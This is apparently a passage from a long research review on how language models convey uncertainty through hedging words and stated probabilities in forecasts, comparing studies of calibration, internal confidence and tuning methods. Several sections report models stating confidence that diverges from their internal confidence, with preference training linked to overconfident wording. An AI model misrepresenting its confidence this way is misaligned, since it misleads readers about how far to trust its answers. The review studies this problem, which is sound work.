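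Kent encountered the same difficulty. He noted that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "unlikely" would probably sound more negative than the writer intended, and his only remedy was to use more words.

A researcher who converts both "a chance" and "doubtful" to 30% has the right number but loses the difference in direction, since "a chance" draws attention to the event happening and "doubtful" to it not happening. Rationales that use these phrases may lead a reader to different decisions. A coding scheme can keep this information by recording each phrase's direction separately from its number.

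Direction also complicates the use of distance from 50%. "Likely" and "unlikely" look like mirror images, but people don't read them that way. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, use average readings from an older review of 20 human studies, in which the numbers for the two words add up to 85 rather than 100. If $l$ is the reading of "likely" and $u$ the reading of "unlikely", the difference between their distances from 50% is

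$$(50 - u) - (l - 50) = 100 - (l + u) = 15$$

These readers place "unlikely" 15 percentage points further from 50% than "likely". A coder who treated the two words as equally firm would find a mismatch between one of them and the stated probability, even if the model had used both exactly as people do.

### Scoring verbal forecasts against outcomes

Despite these problems, verbal forecasts can be scored if the writers and the scorer use the same table to convert words into probabilities. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports this way in 2014. The analysts distinguished very well between events that happened and events that did not. Their forecasts were also well calibrated, and their main fault was underconfidence, meaning that they expressed more uncertainty than their record justified.

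This result concerns human experts with a professional vocabulary, and it compares their wording with outcomes by converting the words to numbers. It would apply most directly to a model whose prompt includes a table of phrases and ranges. Without a shared table, underconfidence is hard to identify. Suppose a researcher's table lists "likely" as 70%, and 85% of the events a model calls "likely" happen. The model is underconfident if it also uses "likely" to mean 70%, but if it uses the word for anything around 85%, its forecasts are calibrated and the table is wrong.

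### How models read probability words

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, by Kejriwal, Tang and Shen in *npj Complexity*, compares the numbers that people and language models attach to hedging words. One of the researchers writes in Stuff that models tend to agree with people about the extremes, but that the study found significant gaps between human and model readings.

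Petridis and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about a newer set of 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what number each of 11 words stands for. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and closely matched the human averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and about 37% among people. The two studies are compatible, since a model can match people on the order and the endpoints but differ from them in between.

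In general, the models attached higher numbers than people did to both positive and negative words. The gap was about two points larger for negative words, but that difference was only marginally significant. The models also treated opposites more symmetrically than people did, and their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to almost 96. If a model chooses words the way it reads them, a person who reads "unlikely" will usually infer a slightly lower probability than the model would.

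A further test checked whether models use words and numbers consistently. The researchers gave a model a number, asked for a suitable phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase stood for. Some error is unavoidable because there are fewer phrases than numbers. If a model has $k$ phrases that divide the scale evenly, each covers $100/k$ points, and the average distance from the middle of such a range is a quarter of its width:

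$$\text{smallest average error} = \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

Using only five phrases to express probabilities would give an average error of 5 points even if everyone agreed on what the phrases meant. GPT-5.5 recovered the original number with an average error of 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 with 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 15. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four smaller models did worse.

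The larger models therefore have their own usable mapping from hedging words to numbers, at least when a word appears alone. In a rationale, the surrounding claim can change the number a model gives a word. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models give the same phrase a higher number when it accompanies a statement the model treats as true than when it accompanies one it treats as false. The effect was much larger than in people. A researcher who asks a model to convert the hedges in a forecast may therefore get numbers that partly reflect that model's own estimate of how likely the event is. Replacing the event with a neutral placeholder before the conversion would reduce this risk.

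### How models choose words for a given probability

Forecasting also requires the reverse skill, choosing a phrase that suits a number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on simulated forecasts. For each forecast, they drew 100 probabilities from a Beta distribution, as if another system had produced them, and put them in a prompt about a subject such as floods, cancer or restaurants. The model had to choose one of seven likelihood phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven uncertainty phrases, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

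The researchers use "calibration" to mean something different from the match between forecasts and outcomes. Their score takes pairs of simulated forecasts that received different phrases and measures how often the stronger phrase went with the higher value. It then applies a penalty if the model used only $r$ of the seven phrases:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of pairs in the right order}\times\frac{\log r}{\log 7}$$

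A model that used five of the seven phrases in perfect order would score 0.83. A model that used all seven in perfect order would score 1, even if every phrase were too strong.

| Model | Likelihood score | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |

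GPT-5.4 also chose the same phrases every time it was given the same prompt. A separate check compared the chosen likelihood phrases with the midpoints of published ranges. GPT-5.4 was off by only 8 points on average, while most of the other models, which were much smaller, were off by 24 to 41 points. The poor likelihood results are therefore weak evidence about the systems that now lead forecasting tournaments.

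By this check, all nine models tended to choose phrases that were too strong, though GPT-5.4 overstated by only about a point. This seems to contradict Petridis and colleagues, who found that the models they tested attached higher numbers to words than people do. Such models should choose weaker phrases for a given number. The difference may come partly from the reference values. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" covers 66–100%, with a midpoint of 83%. A model that calls a 70% chance "likely" overstates it by 13 points relative to that midpoint, but matches the most common answer in Wark's survey.

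The uncertainty scores were low, and even GPT-5.4 mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Stating each distribution's peak and concentration in the prompt didn't help, so the difficulty was not in working out those statistics. But the task may have been unfair, because the simulated distributions were all fairly narrow. Their standard deviations were at most about 7 percentage points, compared with 29 points for someone facing Ellsberg's urn, whose mix of colours is unknown. A writer could reasonably call all of them "somewhat certain" or better, yet a perfect score required using the full range down to "completely uncertain". Judging the phrases by the variance of the distributions instead of their concentration raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57.

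In both halves of the experiment, the models described numbers they were given. A model that writes its own forecast produces the number and the words together, and its rationale may include reasoning that the number doesn't fully reflect. Good phrase selection in the experiment therefore shows that a model can match words to numbers, but not whether it does so in its own forecasts.

### Converting whole sentences

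Rationales contain far more hedges than the 11 words or seven phrases in these tests. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a converter that turns whole sentences into confidence scores. Four models wrote answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from certainty to refusal. Online workers then rated how confident 10,000 of the sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, and each sentence received five ratings.

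The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model, which they call a mapper, and tested it on 1,622 other sentences. Its mean squared error was 51, or a typical error of about 7 points. When asked directly for a score, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 183, or about 14 points. With a prompt from earlier research that asks how "decisive" an answer is, its mean squared error was 278, or about 17 points. This last comparison is partly unfair because the earlier prompt gives refusals the maximum score, while the workers had instructions to give them zero. The test set contains 11 refusals, which could account for as much as 11 × 100²/1,622, or about 68, of the 278.

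The mapper's accuracy is also partly due to how the researchers cleaned the data. For each confidence level, they kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average given by workers who had followed the instructions carefully. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may have come from attentive people who read a hedge differently. The workers also saw examples in which an "I believe" sentence was rated 60 and a "might have been" sentence 30. In Wark's survey, the most frequent answers were 70% for "believe" and 50% for "might". The mapper therefore predicts the average of a group already steered towards agreement. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that either 30% or 70% could be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple".

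In one of their published examples, the sentence "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" contains no hedge, but its five ratings average 78. A coder who scored every unhedged claim as 100% would overstate how certain this one sounds to readers.

The researchers used the mapper to compare hedges with correctness across models. In one condition, the models simply answered the question. In another, the prompt told them to hedge if they were uncertain, and in a third they gave a numerical confidence score. The table shows results for SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer receives more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

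| Model | Calibration error: plain / told to hedge / number | Discrimination: plain / told to hedge / number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.20 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.82 / 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.53 / 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 / 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.81 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 / 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.69 / 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 / 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.57 / 0.56 |

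Hedges were more informative than the stated number for Claude Sonnet 4 and less informative for GPT-5. For most models, they became much more useful when the prompt asked for them. A lack of hedges in a forecast may therefore mean only that nobody asked the model to hedge. Some of the apparent skill also comes from refusals, which the discrimination measure counts as zero confidence. (Whether the hedges match the models' internal confidence is a separate question.)

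These results concern answers to factual questions, and the mapper would need an adjustment before being used on forecasts. It measures how confident a sentence sounds, so "The bridge will almost certainly not reopen" might score 95. A researcher would have to convert that score into a probability of about 5% that the bridge will reopen.

### Treating a hedge as a distribution

Since readers differ, a hedge corresponds to a spread of numbers. Suppose that 100 readers give these interpretations of two phrases (the figures are invented, but similar in shape to the survey results):

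| Reading | Readers of "likely" | Readers of "probably" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 20 | 15 |
| 70% | 40 | 35 |
| 80% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |

The averages are 71.5% and 73%. If a model writes "likely" beside a forecast of 60%, a comparison with the average finds a mismatch of 11.5 points. But a quarter of the readers take "likely" to mean 60% or less, so the model is using the word normally. To judge any stated probability $s$, a researcher can take the share of readers $X$ who are at least as far out on the same side:

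$$t(s) = \min\{P(X \le s),\ P(X \ge s)\}$$

For "likely", $t$ is 0.25 at 60%, 0.10 at 90% and zero at 30%. With a threshold of 0.05, only the 30% forecast contradicts its wording. A stated 70% fits both "likely" and "probably" well, so if a model states 70% in two runs but switches from one word to the other, the reader has no reason to think the forecast changed.

Published scales lead to the same conclusion:

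| Scale | Range for "likely" | Stated 70% | Stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 63–87% | Fits | Too high |
| Wark | 60–80% | Fits | Too high |
| ODNI | 55–80% | Fits | Too high |
| IPCC | 66–100% | Fits | Fits |

"Likely" paired with 90% fits only one of these four scales, so a researcher should not count it as a mismatch unless the model was told which scale to use. "Likely" paired with 30% is a mismatch on all four.

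Small gaps between a hedging word and the stated probability can still matter when they recur across many forecasts, but their size depends on the scale used. If a model's stated probabilities average 78% when it writes "likely", the word is 3 points too weak by Kent's central value and 8 points too weak by Wark's most frequent answer. Comparing the model's forecasts with each other avoids this problem. If the average beside "likely" is 78% on economic questions and 62% on political ones, the 16-point difference shows that the model uses the word differently in the two subjects, whatever number "likely" stands for. This comparison can test a model's consistency without a conversion table, but only data on how people interpret the phrases can show what its audience will understand.

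## Hedging words and the model's own confidence

A hedge can help readers even if they disagree about the probability it stands for, as long as the model hedges more when its internal confidence is lower. In factual question answering, whether a sentence is hedged roughly tracks the model's internal confidence. Which hedge the model uses is a much weaker sign of that confidence, and its meaning varies between tasks.

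### Scoring faithful calibration

Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva proposed the usual score for faithful calibration in 2024. In it, $D$ is how decisive an assertion sounds to a judge model, from 0 to 1, and $C$ is the share of further responses that don't contradict it. For a response with $n$ assertions, the score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|D_i - C_i|$$

For example, a model might answer "The film was probably shot in Malta", and the judge might give this a decisiveness $D$ of 0.7. If 14 of 20 further responses agree and six name another country, the model's confidence $C$ is also 0.7 and the response scores 1. Without "probably", $D$ would be 1 and the score would fall to 0.7.

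A plain average of these scores would reward a model for always sounding certain, because most models answer easy questions consistently. Yona and colleagues sort the responses into ten bins by confidence, average the scores in each bin, and give every bin equal weight. Suppose a model never hedges, and its confidence is 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.15 on another ten. Its plain average is 0.87, but the average of the two bins is 0.55. If the responses fill all ten bins, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

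*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes 0.5 as the score for any wording that is unrelated to confidence. This is too low for mild wording. If a model wrote "possibly" in every sentence, and the judge scored that as 0.5, the average gap across the ten bins would be only 0.25:

$$1 - \frac{0.45 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05}{5} = 0.75$$

The model would score 0.75 even though its wording never changed, so readers could not use the wording to tell its firm answers from its guesses. Milder wording throughout can therefore raise the score without matching the words more closely to the model's confidence.

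The score also needs changing before it can be used for yes/no forecasts, where agreement between runs shows only how stable the answer is. If a model states 80% and writes "probably" in all 20 runs, $C$ is 1, so "probably" counts as underconfident even though it fits the stated 80%. Researchers could replace $C$ with the average stated probability over the runs, but the score would then compare the words with stated numbers instead of internal confidence.

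### The average confidence behind each hedge

Yona and colleagues judge hedges by how people read them. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, in which case a reader who learned the model's habits could rely on the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge $E$, they took the $S$ sentences that contain it and averaged the model's confidence in them. They call the result the marker internal confidence:

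$$\text{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E}\text{conf}(s)$$

To estimate the confidence in a sentence, they drew 20 more responses and counted each contradiction as 1 and each unclear case as a half. With four contradictions and four unclear cases, for instance, the confidence is 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. Here is how the average works for three invented sentences:

| Sentence | Internal confidence |
|---|---|
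| "The film was probably shot in Malta" | 0.95 |
| "The author was probably born in Lagos" | 0.75 |
| "The bridge probably opened in 1931" | 0.40 |

The marker internal confidence of "probably" is (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.40)/3 = 0.70. If the model then writes "probably" in two new answers to similar questions, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, this average is off by 0.1 each time. If it writes "probably" on a science exam where its confidence is 0.97, the average is off by 0.27.

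Liu and Cohan calculated these errors both within and across datasets. They also ranked each model's markers by average confidence and checked whether the ranking stayed the same from one dataset to another. A rank consistency of 1 means the same order everywhere, and 0 means no relation. They treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too, then repeated the analysis without it. These are the results for seven of the models:

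| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank consistency | Rank consistency, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

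GPT-5's hedges predicted its confidence fairly well on similar questions, but the prediction error more than doubled on other tasks. Excluding unhedged sentences lowered rank consistency for 11 of the 13 models, all except Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the apparent consistency therefore came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences.

Unhedged sentences don't always have higher average confidence than hedged ones. On the science exam questions in the SciQ dataset, GPT-5's average confidence was 0.74 for unhedged sentences and 0.81 for sentences with "most likely". The prompt told every model to hedge precisely, so a missing hedge is more informative in this study than in a forecast whose prompt doesn't ask for hedges.

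The drop in rank consistency makes the finer grades look slightly worse than they are. Some hedges are close to synonyms, so a change in their order hardly matters. The figures for Qwen3 32B allow a fairer check with words that differ more:

| Dataset | "probably" | "might" | "possibly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people and works, many obscure) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
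| HaluEval (does a response contain false claims?) | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SelfAware (some questions have no answer) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In one model, confidence was higher with "probably" than with "possibly" on all 11 datasets, by an average of 0.15. A switch between the two words within one task is therefore a modest sign of a change in confidence. The words can't be compared across tasks, because confidence was much higher with "possibly" on SelfAware than with "probably" on SimpleQA. The two largest gaps, 0.43 and 0.41, came from tasks with yes/no questions, which are common in forecasting, but the gap was only 0.09 on another dataset with many such questions.

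The table also shows that a model's wording can be too weak for its internal confidence. On SciQ, Qwen3 32B wrote "probably", which people usually take to mean about 70% to 75%, when its answers were almost perfectly consistent. It may have hedged because the prompt had asked for hedges. Liu and Cohan found more generally that the least faithful responses were concentrated among markers with high average confidence, and suggest that models may write these markers automatically.

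In Liu and Cohan's study, larger models had smaller errors but did not distinguish more sharply between hedges. The spread of a model's markers (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.08 for both Gemini 3 models. Liu and Cohan argue that the models' confidence varied enough to allow a larger spread, since it generally ranged from 0 to 1 on each task. However, a few uncertain answers could produce that range even if nearly all the others had a confidence close to 1. The small spread may therefore mean that newer models choose hedges less carefully, or just that they give more consistent answers. The larger models' markers do form several separate clusters in the plots, which suggests a few coarse levels of confidence.

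Even if a model used hedging words consistently in its own way, that would be of limited use to someone who reads only one forecast. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* argues that models should imitate human ways of communicating uncertainty, and such a reader depends on them doing so. A researcher with thousands of forecasts from one model can build a table of the probabilities that go with each hedge, but Liu and Cohan's results suggest building a separate table for each kind of question.

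### Words against stated numbers

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tied hedges to accuracy instead of internal confidence. They defined the value of "probably" as the share of answers containing it that are correct. If the invented answers about Malta and Lagos are right and the one about the bridge is wrong, that value is 0.67. Internal confidence and accuracy can differ greatly when a model keeps making the same mistake. A model that gives the same wrong date in every run has full internal confidence and zero accuracy, so an unhedged answer would be faithful to that confidence but misleading.

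Liu and colleagues also asked the models for numerical confidence, which allows a direct comparison. They learned the value of each hedge from training questions with known answers, then tested it on new questions from the same dataset or from a different one. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, so lower is better:

| Model | Hedges, same dataset | Hedges, other datasets | Stated number |
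|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.7 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Average of all seven models | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 |

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, hedges did better than the stated numbers for every model except GPT-4o. But this comparison favours the hedges, because the researchers used known answers to convert them to numbers and left the stated numbers uncorrected. The same training questions could have been used to correct the stated numbers, for example by changing 95% to 70% if a model's "95%" answers were right 70% of the time. When the questions came from different datasets, the hedges lost most of this advantage and did slightly worse on average than the uncorrected numbers. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer hedges to numbers, and all seven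 models it tested are now old.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared hedges, abstention and numbers on 450 short logic stories. In one kind of story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the text rules out two of them. The reader can then be certain where it is. In 300 of the stories, the text rules out too little, so the right response is uncertain. The researchers tested each story in three separate runs:

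| Format | What counted as an uncertain response | Share of uncertain stories with a wrongly certain response |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence in words | A hedge such as "might" or "could" | 14% |
| Answering, or abstaining | "I don't know" | 27% |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 | Any score below 5 | 80% |

The same model was overconfident far more often in its numerical scores than in its words on the same stories. Even a score of 4 counted as uncertain, so a strict threshold can't explain the difference. The model also put most of its raw token probability on a score of 5 in the uncertain stories.

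The numerical prompt may explain part of the gap. It asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", and the model had to give its score without first stating an answer. A score of 5 could mean complete confidence that the pencil is in the blue box or complete confidence that nobody can tell. The sentence "The pencil might be in the blue box" doesn't have this ambiguity. The experiment also used one small model, Qwen3 4B, with its reasoning mode off, and compared its responses with what logic permits, not with internal confidence or real events. It shows that a model's words and numbers can differ sharply, but not that numbers are generally worse.

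The separate runs are also a limitation for forecasts, which usually contain the hedge and the number together. Whichever the model writes first can influence the other, so the two may agree better than they do in separate runs without either being more accurate.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger study of 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They use "linguistic confidence" to mean a score from 0 to 10 that the model gives its own answer, so their main results compare stated numbers, rather than hedging words, with internal confidence. On eight tasks with fixed options, internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to the option it chose. On two open-ended tasks, it is based on how much five sampled answers vary in meaning.

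Across individual answers on the fixed-option tasks, the average correlation between the stated score and internal confidence was only 0.135, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the other. When the researchers first averaged both measures over each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. The averages make the stated scores look fairly informative, but the scores are little help in deciding which of a model's answers to doubt. Averages can mislead in the same way about hedges in forecasts. A model that hedges more on political questions than on economic ones, and is less sure of them, may still place its hedges almost at random within each subject.

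The correlation is weak in large part because many models gave almost every answer a score near the top of the scale, so the scores barely separate firm answers from doubtful ones. Models with more varied scores tended to have higher correlations, but their scores also tended to be further from the internal probabilities. Forecast probabilities are less likely to bunch together, since forecasters have reason to use the whole range from 0 to 100%. The figure of 0.135 is therefore a poor guide to how well forecast probabilities match internal confidence.

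Criticism, praise and even irrelevant text before the question all increased the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to their internal confidence. Telling the models to report their internal probabilities made no significant difference. A change in a forecasting prompt's tone could therefore make a model seem more confident even though its evidence is the same.

Only a small additional experiment by Zhang and colleagues compares confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in numbers. GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, and the researchers combined the answers by a vote. When all votes counted equally, 73.1% of the combined answers were correct. When the model also labelled each answer "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain", and the labels counted for three, two or one votes, accuracy was 75.3%. With scores from 0 to 10 as the weights instead,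 it was 78.3%. The numbers did better, but they had 11 levels and the words only three, and a score of zero could remove an answer from the vote. A fair test would use the same number of levels and the same weights for both.

Neither words nor numbers did consistently better in these comparisons. Words did better on Mazzaccara and colleagues' logic stories, and numbers did better in the vote. In Tao and colleagues' results on difficult factual questions, which did better depended on the model. Anyone who wants to use hedges to correct a forecast probability, or a probability to correct hedges, has to test the specific model and prompt they are using.

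### Why words and internal confidence come apart

The best-known explanation is preference training, in which developers ask people to compare responses and then train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. If people favour responses that sound sure, the model learns to leave out hedges whatever its internal confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found a bias against uncertain wording in such preference data. In their experiments, users relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not those answers expressed certainty. Leaving out a hedge can therefore mislead readers even if the model never claims to be certain.

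The models that Zhou and colleagues studied are long out of date, and the newer evidence is only partly in line with their explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions tuned to follow instructions:

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated score with internal confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
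| Distance between stated score and internal confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Gap between stated score and accuracy | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The tuned models were more overconfident, as the explanation predicts. But their scores followed internal confidence slightly better, if anything (p = 0.054), and the association was usually stronger for them on the open-ended tasks too. Tuning seems to have made the models sound surer overall, but their scores still tended to rise with internal confidence.

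Even the rise in overconfidence isn't clear evidence against preference training in particular. Instruction tuning normally also includes training on example responses, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know which part is responsible. The prompts for the base models also contained two worked examples, while those for the tuned models contained instructions. Tuning can also change the token probabilities that the models' statements are compared with. In large tuned models these were often close to 1, so a mismatch may come from distorted internal probabilities as well as from overconfident statements.

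No study discussed here answers this question for the leading models of 2026. Liu and Cohan included Gemini 3.1 Pro, but all their models had already had preference training. A proper test would compare the same model's hedges before and after that training, with everything else unchanged.

To find a cause inside the model, Mazzaccara and colleagues broke its computation down into "features", patterns of activity that they could measure and change, and identified 20 linked to uncertain wording. When they suppressed these features in stories where the model had been correctly uncertain, the share of correct responses fell from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty had no effect on responses that expressed certainty. They conclude that certainty is the model's default and that the model writes "might" only when a small group of features overrides that default.

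Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences. The same change turned 30 of 82 wrong commitments into "I don't know", but it corrected only one of 241 overconfident scores. The model's words and abstentions therefore share part of a mechanism that barely affects its numerical scores. The scores may have changed so little because the model gave the top score an average probability of 0.95 in those cases, which left the features little chance to change it. If larger models work similarly, a forecast's hedges could contain some information that its number lacks, but nobody has shown this for forecasts.

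According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model has internal information about whether its answers are right but doesn't express it in its output, which the paper calls a "readout failure". The paper cites tests of seven frontier models in which the confidence they expressed was too uninformative to count as valid. A measure based on token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* adds that expressed confidence may reflect a learned style of communication. Both accounts are compatible with preference training as a cause, since that training could teach a confident style that hides the internal information.

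### Training, prompting and rewriting

If the information is there, training might teach a model to express it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* does this with a method called faithful uncertainty tuning, which builds its training data from the model's own answers:

1. Draw ten answers to each question.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
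3. Add a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70.
4. Train the model to produce the hedged answers.

The method needs no correct answers, because it aims to match the model's internal confidence and not the truth. The table gives the faithful calibration scores on PopQA, the dataset that also supplied the training questions:

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asks for hedges | Tuned, hedge within the sentence | Tuned, hedge added at the end |
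|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

OLMo 2 13B also improved on two other sets of factual questions, with scores of 0.76 and 0.77 when the hedge was within the sentence. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

These improvements are large, but a model that wrote "possibly" every time could score about 0.75, so the scores alone don't show how closely the new hedges follow confidence. The hedges do vary sensibly in the published examples, where the tuned model called one director "very likely" and another "unlikely". The correlation between decisiveness and confidence would be a better test, because a model that never changed its wording would show no correlation.

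Training of this kind doesn't always work. The full title of *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a negative result for the planned experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and then a "post-hoc rescue", meaning a success that the researchers had not specified in advance.

A prompt is much cheaper than training. The paper *MetaFaith* introduced prompts that tell a model it has a good awareness of its own uncertainty. According to Liu and Cohan, such prompts bring hedges closer to internal confidence when people's readings define what the hedges mean. They then tried one on four models and measured how widely the average confidence varied between hedges:

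| Model | Spread with ordinary prompt | Spread with metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.17 | 0.12 |

With the metacognitive prompt, the hedges became harder to tell apart by the confidence behind them in all four models. This may be because the prompt leads the models to choose milder words in general, which can raise the faithful calibration score without adding information. Liu and Cohan did not test this explanation. A metacognitive prompt could even be harmful for coding forecasts, because coders try to measure the differences between hedges.

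Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answers afterwards. They estimate its confidence, for example from how often repeated answers agree, and use questions with known answers to correct that estimate. The correction turns a confidence $\mu$ into

$$\mu' = \sigma\left(w\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the data determine $w$ and $b$. With $w$ = 0.5 and $b$ = −0.5, for instance, a confidence of 0.90 becomes about 0.65. The system then looks up hedges that convey roughly the corrected figure, and another language model works one of them into the answer.

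When agreement between answers was the starting point, the gap between conveyed confidence and accuracy shrank by 45% to 59% on three datasets. It still shrank by 30% to 62% when the correction came from a different dataset. Yeh and colleagues also report reductions of up to 66% in "faithfulness divergence", which measures how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was correct. Despite its name, this measure compares wording with correctness, so it can't show whether the words match the model's internal confidence.

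The readers in the experiment were three small language models. They both rated the hedges for the lookup table and judged the finished answers, so some of the improvement may come from choosing words that suit these judges. Yeh and colleagues checked the judges against human ratings of other sentences, but people might still see a smaller improvement in the rewritten answers.

Rewriting a forecast's hedges removes any information they carried beyond the stated probability, a loss that doesn't matter much in question answering. If a system corrects a forecast from 90% to 65% and then replaces "almost certainly" with "likely", the words match the number only because the system based them on it. Researchers who want to know whether a model's wording adds information to its forecast probability would need to keep the original text.

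## Alternative scenarios

An alternative scenario describes how things could turn out differently. It affects a forecast only in proportion to its likelihood, which may be missing from the rationale, and some scenarios don't count against the forecast event at all. This limits the use of scenarios as a check on the stated probability, even though they seem better suited to it than a word like "probably", which weakens a forecast without giving a reason.

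### Rival outcomes, other routes and remote possibilities

A rationale for the 80% forecast that the Harwick bridge will reopen before 1 March could include any of these sentences:

| Scenario | Kind | Effect on the chance of reopening in time |
|---|---|---|
| "If inspectors find cracks in the northern piers, repairs would push the reopening into April" | Rival outcome | Lowers it, perhaps by a lot |
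| "If the new lamps arrive late, the city will open the bridge with temporary lighting" | Different route to the same outcome | Doesn't lower it |
| "A flood could wash away the temporary supports" | Remote possibility | Lowers it slightly |

In the sentence about the lamps, events take an unexpected course, but the bridge still reopens on time. A backup plan like this can justify a higher forecast. If the main plan has a 70% chance of success and the backup works half the time when the main plan fails, the total chance of success is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%.

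Rival outcomes and remote possibilities both make the event less likely, but by very different amounts. Five separate disasters with a 0.5% chance each can lower a forecast by at most 2.5 points, while a single problem with a 20% chance, such as cracked piers, can lower it by up to 20 points.

For forecasts below 50%, the alternative scenario is usually one in which the event happens. FutureSearch's 7% forecast that respiratory infections would halve, for example, describes AI greatly accelerating science. That is a rival to the outcome FutureSearch expects, but it counts in favour of the event. (A pending event, such as a load test, is only a stated unknown until the rationale describes what would follow from the result.)

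### The coherence test

The scenarios in a rationale imply a probability of their own. If the scenarios $S_1, \dots, S_n$ exclude one another and cover every possibility, the chance of an event $E$ is

$$P(E) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(S_i)\,P(E \mid S_i)$$

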